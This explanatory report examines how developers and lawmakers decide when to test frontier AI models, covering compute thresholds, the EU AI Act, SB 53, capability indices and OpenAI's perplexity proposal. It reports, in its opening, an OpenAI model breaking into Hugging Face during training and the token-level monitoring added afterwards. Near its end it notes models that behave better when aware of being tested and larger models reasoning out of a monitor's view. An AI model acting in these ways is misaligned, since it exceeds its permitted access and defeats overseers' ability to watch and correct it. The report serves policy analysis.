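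OpenAI had also not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model "of Sol capability or higher" uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. (GPT-5.6 Sol was its leading model before Astra.) Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored.

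This rule compares models with a known model, much as effective compute did. Staff must still estimate how capable a model is before they know whether the rule applies, which is the same weakness that left the break-in unmonitored. Astra is the exception, because once OpenAI decided that it might be Critical, the company required monitoring whenever the model used tools, for any purpose.

A proposal from September avoids some of this guesswork. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The trigger would then be the reinforcement learning stage itself, which pretraining loss does not measure.

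So far these are guidelines. OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to formalize the practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse at release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the *Preparedness Framework* by early December 2026, although it has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance.

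Reinforcement learning is closer to being the cause of this revision than of any earlier one, though for a new reason. The compute checkpoints of 2023 were meant to stop developers from unknowingly training a dangerous model. By 2026, OpenAI also had to worry about what a model might do during training and testing, when it could run code and might find a way onto the internet.

### Google DeepMind and the later frameworks

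Google DeepMind removed the sixfold compute step in version 2.0 of its framework, in February 2025. It kept its early-warning tests and said it would run them regularly, but did not specify a multiple of compute or a number of months. It also planned to test models that showed an exceptional increase in capability. That August, Google reviewed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think separately, citing "exceptional differences" from earlier models, which looks like an application of that rule. A third version, in September 2025, extended the framework to harmful manipulation and large internal deployments but did not restore the compute step.

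Under the first version, outsiders could work out that the sixfold step might leave no safety buffer in the worst case. The revised version states no interval, so they can no longer do that calculation. The change came five months after o1, so reasoning models may have prompted it, but Google DeepMind had only ever described the sixfold step as an aim and may have found it impractical.

Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks or drafts in early 2025, and none of them scheduled tests by multiples of effective compute. They relied instead on descriptions of dangerous abilities, benchmark results and stages such as release. METR's comparison of developers' policies also describes the timing of tests by stage: before deployment, during training and after deployment. The four companies wrote their first frameworks after o1 appeared, so they may have seen that compute steps were becoming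 less useful. It is just as possible that they preferred a rule that was easier to follow.

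## Do compute thresholds in law cope any better?

By early 2026 the leading developers had dropped their compute steps, but California and New York had put compute figures into statute after o1 appeared, and the European Union had kept the one it chose before. Reasoning training causes fewer problems for these scope thresholds than for checkpoints. A checkpoint works only if compute rises measurably from one model to the next, and early reasoning training hardly raised the count of operations. A scope threshold only divides models by their total compute, so a model well over the line before reasoning training stays over it, and its developer's legal duties continue. The problem is a model that stays below the line but becomes as capable as the models above it.

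### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) that pose a "systemic risk", for example to public health or security. Developers must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes compute for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic data (training material written by a model), unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model writes 100 solutions and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers can leave out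 safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of separate models that score answers or of a larger "parent" model that the new one learns to imitate. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the guidelines as non-binding in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run as work on the same model. Reasoning training therefore adds to the model's compute total and doesn't create a new model. The developer must keep tracking that total, even after release, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends.

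A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning took about 2 percent as much compute as pretraining, so another company giving DeepSeek's base model the same training would have fallen far short of a third, even though the training would have greatly changed the model's abilities. The rule rests on the assumption that a large change in capability takes a large amount of compute, and reasoning models are the clearest exception. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first and kept the option of revising it.

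California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law does not mention synthetic data. Its main duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

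New York's original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also covered models trained to imitate those models, a process called distillation. Lawmakers then removed the cost test and the distillation rule, and adopted California's $500 million revenue test. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

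The distillation rule would have been useful for reasoning models. Nvidia and Microsoft built theirs partly by fine-tuning on reasoning from other developers' models, and fine-tuning takes little compute. Without the rule, when a small model learns to reason from a very large one, only the compute used to train the small model counts toward the threshold.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used the figure of 10^26, requiring companies to report on models above it. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

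| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | more than 10^25 FLOP | more than 10^26 operations |
| Reinforcement learning | counts | counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | counts | not mentioned |
| Thinking at run time | does not count | does not count |
| Revenue test | none | over $500 million, for the main duties |
| Can regulators cover a model below the line? | yes, by designating it | no |

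Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer users. The AI Act refers to work done to enhance a model "prior to deployment", and California's definition lists only training and modification. A developer could therefore have a released model use a hundred times more compute on each answer without adding to the legal total.

Counting reinforcement learning will matter more as developers use more of it. Ord estimates that Grok 4's post-training used about 10^26 FLOP, roughly the same as its pretraining. If California counted only pretraining, Grok 4 would be too close to the state's threshold to tell whether it exceeded it. The total for both stages is about twice the threshold.

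### DeepSeek at a third of the line

For R1, counting the reinforcement learning made little difference. The usual shortcut gives the compute for pretraining its base model, which activates 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. R1 nevertheless rivalled o1 in mathematics, and the reasoning stage that made this possible added at most about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek could have used 100 times as much reinforcement learning and still been below the EU threshold.

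The calculation has to use active parameters, because the law counts only operations that are actually performed, and R1 does not use most of its parameters for any given token. Using its total of 671 billion parameters in the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold. The Commission offers the six-operations formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

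DeepSeek's chip records give a rough check on the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The company reported 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, each of which can do about 10^15 operations per second at the usual precision. At full speed, the chips would have done about 10^25 operations. The estimate therefore implies they ran at a third of that speed, which is believable for a large training run. The Commission lets developers use either method and accepts an error of up to 30 percent, which is far too little to put R1 over the threshold.

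If reasoning training was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining, as Epoch AI estimated for some tests, R1 performed on those tests like an ordinary model trained with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU would have presumed that such a model posed a systemic risk, but California would still have left it out.

DeepSeek released R1 under an open licence, and the EU's AI Act exempts openly licensed models from several documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. A powerful open model below the compute threshold therefore avoids both the systemic-risk rules and some of the basic ones.

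### Can the EU cover such a model anyway?

The EU can cover a model like R1 because the compute figure is only a presumption. The Act's underlying test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, results on capability tests, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and how many businesses and people use it.

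The presumption can also wrongly cover a model that is not among the most advanced. A developer whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can try to show this, for example with test scores. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission does not accept good safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

A developer has to report itself when a model crosses the compute threshold, but no equally definite rule requires it to report a reasoning model below the threshold that turned out better than expected. Someone at the Commission or on the expert panel has to notice the model, gather evidence and make a case. R1 was easy to notice because DeepSeek published its methods and scores, and newspapers around the world wrote about it. A model from a less open developer might be noticed much later.

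By the time the Commission designates a model, it may also no longer meet the Act's definition of "high-impact". The term means comparable to the best models available, so the standard rises as those models improve. R1 came close to that standard in January 2025 but would be far below it in late 2026, even though its ability to help someone do harm has not shrunk. The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then, including R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

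The Commission has not made this route a priority. It put off work on the criteria for designating models, according to an internal document that Bertuzzi reported on in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). The existing criteria still apply, but they have no scores or weights, so a developer below the compute threshold cannot easily tell whether its model qualifies.

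The same document listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

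Many of those models will be well behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but R1 is a reason to lower it, and no single number solves both problems. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP would cover fewer ordinary models but leave more room below it for efficient reasoning models. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered R1, along with many models that nobody worries about.

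### Can longer thinking carry a model past the line?

R1 shows that reasoning training can improve a model that is below the compute threshold. Ord's broader concern covers inference both at deployment and during training, and the laws treat the two very differently.

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute at deployment and performs like a model trained with 10^27. Its training compute would be a tenth of the EU threshold, but its abilities would match those of a model trained with ten times California's threshold. Few people could afford this for every task, but if an ordinary answer costs one cent, 10,000 times as much compute costs $100, which someone might pay for an important task. Ord suggests that deep research, which runs on o3, may already have outperformed a model pretrained with 10^26 FLOP while remaining below that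 figure itself.

More reliance on inference would also make it harder for governments to find powerful models. A big pretraining run needs one huge data center, but a company can spread inference over many smaller ones. Governments would then learn less about who is using the most capable AI by watching the largest sites.

Ruiloba Portilla replied in August 2026. He was a fellow in a program run by the technical governance team of MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He wrote for himself, not the institute, but its proposal depends heavily on compute limits, so he had good reason to examine the question. He found that in every period he studied, scores level off as models use more tokens.

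Ruiloba Portilla and Ord hardly disagree on the rate of exchange. Ord's figure is 10,000 times more inference compute to make up for 1,000 times less training compute. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts imply about 3,000 times more, and his stated rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each one of training saved implies about 16,000. They disagree about whether the exchange can continue that far. Ruiloba Portilla thinks a model's training limits how much it can gain from longer thinking, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would probably stop improving well before it matched one trained with 10^27. Ord also expects plateaus, but thinks companies will keep pushing them back. He points out that o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, a small early reasoning model.

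A comparison of two open OpenAI models released on the same day supports the reply. The larger one took nine times more compute to train and scored higher at every thinking setting. Its advantage was generally greatest on the harder tests, and on a test of scientific programming it gained about five times as much from each additional token. If this pattern holds for other models, a training threshold already covers the models that benefit most from inference on hard tasks.

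This comparison covers only one pair of models, with a few settings each. On a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens. Ruiloba Portilla also did not study repeated attempts at the same task, which may be the most useful way for an attacker to spend money. In his data, newer models can use larger budgets before their performance levels off. The evidence makes Ord's jump from 10^24 to 10^27 look unlikely today, but a tenfold jump would matter for a model just below a legal threshold.

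### When a model's thinking becomes training data

Both of them worry more about inference during training. Ord models it on AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's system for the board game Go. It began with a network that chose moves at random. Two copies of the network played each other with the help of a search program, which looked many moves ahead and so played better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search found, and repeated the process with the improved network.

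After 29 million games, the full system had a rating of 5,185, far above the 3,739 of the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. The network had learned much of what the search once had to work out at every move.

A developer might do the same with a language model by letting it think at length, training it to reach the same answers quickly, and repeating the process. The finished model would be more capable without costing more to run. In October 2025, Ord knew of no company that had made this work, and he listed several ways it could stall. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe the process either, but he found that the conditions for it were improving. Developers are training smaller models for longer, which makes inference cheaper. The cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests was falling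 about 73-fold a year by his main estimate, or 27-fold by another that left out an unusual group of models.

The EU's counting method handles part of this well because it includes the thinking that produces private training data. A developer that relies heavily on such thinking should therefore approach the threshold sooner. But the result depends on how the developer organizes the work. Suppose it runs five rounds of 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, including the thinking. If it keeps training the same network, the total is 1.5 × 10^25 and the model is over the threshold. If it instead trains a fresh network in each round to imitate the last one, it can leave out the training of the earlier networks. The fifth model then counts for only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, although it benefits from all five rounds.

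Ord's other concern is secrecy. A company's duties under EU law depend on it placing its model on the European market, so a developer could go through many rounds of improvement before outsiders knew. The Commission has narrowed this gap slightly by treating a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product or service it provides to others. A model that only helps researchers build the next model might not count.

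California goes further for models above its threshold. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public does not see these summaries, but at least one government office learns something about unreleased models from them.

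### A first filter needs a second one

Defenders of compute thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, want to use compute only to pick out the models that deserve closer testing. Ord largely accepts this. He had earlier written that inference scaling could "derail" governance based on training compute. In October 2025 he still thought it could "undermine" such rules, but added that regulators did not necessarily have to abandon them. The most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute, and they can use inference scaling too.

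Compute thresholds also have practical advantages over capability tests. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Compute does well on the first two criteria, while a capability test does badly because nobody can run it before the model exists and the result depends on how long the model may think. Outsiders can't easily verify either measure, partly because developers seldom publish their compute.

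But a first filter is safe only if something can catch what it misses. The EU can designate models that its threshold misses, though the process is slow. In California, a model below 10^26 operations is outside the law, so compute alone determines which models are covered. Lawmakers knew this and wrote in the statute that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The yearly review can recommend such a change, but the legislature would have to pass it.

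Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold. A law could cover any model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and any model above perhaps 10^24 FLOP that is later trained to reason at length. The lower threshold would have covered R1. But most leading models now have reasoning training, so it would apply to nearly all of them.

MIRI's proposed international agreement would limit post-training directly. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and post-training above 10^23 FLOP on existing models. DeepSeek's base model used about three times as much compute as the first limit allows. But if DeepSeek had started from an existing model, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, at no more than about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, would have fit under the second limit. Even a limit designed for post-training could therefore have allowed one of the most important examples of it.

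### Trigger points behind the threshold

The EU's rules about when to test are more flexible than its rules about whom to cover. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of systemic-risk models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must carry out a full risk assessment before release. They must also define trigger points for lighter tests, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life. Under the Code, these trigger points can depend on, for example, time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the tools and permissions a model has, or inference compute.

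Inference compute is on the list, so a company could promise, for instance, to test again whenever it doubled the longest thinking time available to customers. The Code also gives increased inference compute as an example of a change that may require a developer to update a model's safety report. OpenAI released o3-pro a month before the Code appeared and relied on the existing safety report for o3. A similar product from a company that had signed the Code would at least raise the question of whether the old report was still good enough.

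But the list only gives examples, and each company chooses its own triggers. A company could choose to test every few months and before each release, and leave out inference compute. The triggers also apply only to models with systemic risk, and a model normally gets that status by crossing a training compute threshold that ignores inference. A model like R1 would have to be designated as having systemic risk before the triggers applied, however much compute it could use at inference.

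OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company meets the California law and the EU Code. It covers the models that those laws cover, so its scope depends on their compute thresholds. OpenAI contrasts this with its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, which it says "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". If OpenAI built a small, dangerous reasoning model that stayed below every legal threshold, only the voluntary policy would clearly require tests.

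The new legal document is broader than OpenAI's voluntary policy in one respect, because it includes harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the EU Code. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the voluntary policy in April 2025. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and has set no capability levels for it. It expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand.

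Legal frameworks are also harder to change quietly. When OpenAI removed its twofold compute step in 2025, it left the change off its list of revisions. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its legal framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That duty covers the framework filed under the law, which OpenAI keeps separate from its *Preparedness Framework*.

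## What could replace compute as the trigger for testing?

A replacement for the compute checkpoint has to prompt a test soon after a model becomes more dangerous, whatever caused the change. OpenAI's o1 is a good trial case because it was far more capable than GPT-4o at the same pretraining loss. Several alternatives would have prompted a test of o1, but some would have missed important models that came a few months later.

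### Testing by the calendar

The simplest rule is to test the company's most capable model on fixed dates, say every three months. Nobody has to measure anything to know that a test is due, so a model trained by a new method would still be tested before long. The rule would eventually have required a test of o1, though perhaps not before the launch. Outside testers had versions of o1-preview for about five or six weeks before customers did. A quarterly test date chosen at random would have had a little less than a one-in-two chance of falling in that period, and a six-monthly one less than a one-in-four chance.

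A fixed interval also suits only one pace of progress. Quarterly tests would mostly have found small changes between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but in 2026 models could improve a great deal between two tests. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives scores on Anthropic's capability index for three models that the company had built but not released. The scores rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November. That gain of 10.5 points in about three months is two-thirds of the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

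If tests follow a calendar, a developer that wants an easy result can arrange its training so that the next big model is unfinished on the test date. An outside auditor could prevent this by choosing dates at short notice, but the developer would then have to keep its tests ready all year. However, outsiders can easily see when a test is late if the developer publishes the date of each test and the model it tested.

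### Testing before release or internal use

A rule that requires tests before every release would have covered o1, which OpenAI did test before launch. The rule applies however a model is trained, but the developer can still argue about what counts as a release, as with o3-pro, which was o3 set to reason for longer.

The larger gap in a rule limited to public releases is that it would not have required tests of Anthropic's internal models, although Anthropic may well have tested them anyway. Its internal model from August had a pretraining loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, its strongest released model in early December. Its internal model from November scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the index.

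Extending the rule to large internal deployments requires a definition of "large." It could depend on how many employees use the model, how much text it generates, or whether it is allowed to work unsupervised on AI research. A company can also introduce a model gradually, first to ten researchers and then to fifty, so that no single day is clearly the date of deployment.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a cooling-off period that would avoid some of this. After a new frontier model finishes training, its developer would wait several days before using it for AI capabilities research, and could test it during the wait. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Without such evaluators, nobody outside the company can tell when internal use began. Even a strict version of the rule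 would start after training, too late for an accident like the Hugging Face break-in.

### Testing when an index rises

A capability index combines many automated tests into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 37 benchmarks, by the count of Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* To combine them, Epoch AI uses a kind of statistical model that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers:

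expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Fitting the formula to all the results at once gives a value of C for every model, including models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

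Suppose a developer had to run its full dangerous-capability tests whenever a new model scored at least five points higher than the last one it had fully tested. With the scores that Epoch AI has since published, OpenAI's record would look like this:

| Model | ECI | Rise since last full test | Full test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 129.1 | (starting point) | |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 135.8 | 6.7 | yes |
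| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.9 | yes |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 | no |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 7.3 | yes |

The rule would have triggered testing of o1 twice, and of DeepSeek's R1, which scored 6.6 points higher than V3 less than four weeks after V3 came out. But it would have missed o3, an early version of which powered deep research, the first OpenAI model rated Medium for hacking. A four-point step would have included o3 by only 0.4 points. The 90 percent confidence interval for o3's score runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so whether OpenAI had to run the tests could have depended on chance.

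Anthropic's models show a worse failure. Claude Opus 4 scored only 1.2 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a smaller gap than any sensible step for triggering tests. Yet Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed level 3 protections, partly because it did better on tasks about acquiring viruses. Like effective compute, an average over many fields can hide a rise in one dangerous ability, unless the developer also keeps separate indices for biology and hacking.

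An index adjusts to the pace of progress, unlike a calendar. After the first reasoning models appeared, the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning training. A rule that required testing after every five-point gain would therefore apply about every four months at the faster pace and every ten months at the slower one. The rule has to compare individual models, though, because a change in the trend shows up too late. Epoch AI now dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, but it could only estimate that date after later models had come out.

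The index also needs a steady supply of hard tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic used the index for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that most benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made its score less certain. Outsiders can calculate scores only for models they can use. When Todd wrote about Mythos Preview, Epoch AI had not published an official score for it.

A developer could keep a model's score on a general index down by giving the model little time to think, unless the rule fixed the inference budget. Deliberately training the model to do badly is less attractive, since such an index measures much of what customers pay for.

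### Counting all the compute

Another option is to keep compute as the trigger but count all of it, including what is used for reinforcement learning, generating training data, and inference. This would probably not have prompted a test of o1. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning added only about 2 percent to its pretraining operations, and nothing suggests that o1's added close to the 100 percent needed for even a twofold increase. The count would capture later models better, since Grok 4's reinforcement learning alone may have doubled its total.

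A compute threshold that includes inference has to specify which inference counts. A model the size of R1 takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so it would have to generate roughly 45 trillion tokens to match the compute used in its pretraining. A popular service might generate that many by answering ordinary questions, but this wouldn't make the model more capable, so the total would mostly measure how many customers the company has.

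Inference per task is a more informative trigger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking on, generated up to 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor. At Ord's exchange rate, ten times more inference helps as much as three to ten times more pretraining, so a thirtyfold increase is worth 5 to 30 times more pretraining. Even the lower figure would exceed Anthropic's old fourfold threshold for testing, and a similar rule would probably have triggered testing of o1 as well. But the exchange rate varies by task, so this trigger would require the same kind of uncertain conversions that made effective compute hard to use.

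Better methods undermine any fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a company could use the same amount of compute as the year before and still improve as much as if it had used six times more with the older methods.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread, reports his clarification that this includes reinforcement learning. A reply in the thread points out that because he said "most", the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

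According to 机器之心, Kaplan went further and thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish and Kaplan were the first two names on the 2020 scaling-law study, which helped make compute look like a good predictor.

Kaplan added that compute may still be the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. If he is right, a company's total compute may be a better guide to its progress than the compute used for any one model.

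### Covering the company

A law can assign duties by company instead of by model. For example, it could require any developer that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research to assess all its models. Regulators would not need to estimate how much reasoning training improves a model. The rule would have covered o1, since OpenAI was already spending billions of dollars a year on compute.

Company size doesn't determine when to test, however. OpenAI was just as large the week before it had a working version of o1 as the week after. A company-based rule must therefore set test dates another way, such as by the calendar or by release. It does cover models that a compute threshold would exempt, such as a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

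California's $500 million revenue test leaves out a research company that has raised billions but sells nothing, and that may be the kind of company with a powerful unreleased model. A test based on spending would cover that company but could miss an efficient developer. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 and the reasoning stage of R1 together cost less than $6 million at rental prices, not counting experiments, and outsiders don't know DeepSeek's full budget.

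A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its work among subsidiaries, so a law has to apply the threshold to the combined spending of affiliated firms. Auditors already combine affiliates' spending for ordinary accounts. They have less experience deciding whether a data center was used to serve customers or train a model, and a company could dispute that classification to stay under the threshold.

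A trigger can also combine developer size with compute. 机器之心 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has called for lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP for large developers. That would cover more of Anthropic's own models without burdening small companies that train models of the same size.

### OpenAI proposes perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed tracking a quantity that developers can measure before reasoning training begins. Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text it has not seen before. Testers record the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the logarithms:

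loss = −average of ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

In 2023, Anthropic suggested using this loss to track effective compute. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss on OpenAI's test code, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5 if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading released model, has a loss of 0.761 and a perplexity of about 2.1.

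Pachocki argued for perplexity on November 22. He described pretraining as learning to compress text, since a good predictor can store the same text in less space by giving likely tokens short codes. In his view, the other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a proposal by Pachocki that would use a model's loss as a trigger for testing. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, a perplexity of about 2. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and to have critics attack the safety arguments for them, by the time anyone first uses them.

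He also proposes "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible condition for crossing them is having a successor to today's practice of reading a model's chain of thought.

OpenAI may be close to that range. Its unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, 0.029 lower than Astra's. Another improvement of the same size would bring it to 0.703.

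On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Those limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but did not propose a first limit, an inspector, or a penalty for breaking the rules.

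### Why reasoning gains escape it

Perplexity is pretraining loss in another form, so neither reinforcement learning nor longer thinking changes it, and a perplexity trigger would not have prompted a test of o1. The problem continued after o1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. His conclusion fits badly with Pachocki's claim that surprising new capabilities mainly come from better compression. The loss may look flatter than it was, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the test used little text.

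Pachocki's case is stronger for 2026, when pretraining began to improve quickly again. But a METR analysis cited by 机器之心 found that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, with no comparable acceleration in ECI. A developer that estimated capability from loss would have underestimated progress in 2024 and probably overestimated it in 2026.

Comparing models from different companies is another problem, though an easier one. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 120 on a page. A model that splits the page into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.2 per token, while one that splits it into 150 has a loss of 0.8 per token and looks much better. Davidmanheim warned that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit would treat Anthropic's models as closer to the threshold. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens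 would remove most of the distortion, and people at OpenAI quickly replied that an adjustment was not hard.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to using it as the basis for a limit.

His first objection was that the limit leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports the same example. In its defense, OpenAI says Pachocki had admitted the omission and asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

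Kaplan also argued that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making its final model worse. It could change how quickly the model's learning slows down at the end of pretraining, train the model partly on a task other than predicting the next token, or let the format of its training text drift from that of the test. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so a worse figure would barely hurt the company's business. But to lower its score on a general capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

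*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z. Auditors would notice this trick at once, but they would have more trouble if a company had plausible technical reasons for changing its training objective. They would then need to read the company's code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out hidden ability.

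Kaplan's last objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies to train smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model earns rewards, and a mistake in one of them can teach bad behavior. He offered some evidence from four models that went through later training at about the same time. In an automated audit where lower scores mean less misbehavior, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

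This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledged. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, and may have behaved better partly because of it. Larger pretrained models also pose a risk because they can do more reasoning without writing it down where a monitor can read it. Kaplan replied that the monitoring models would improve too.

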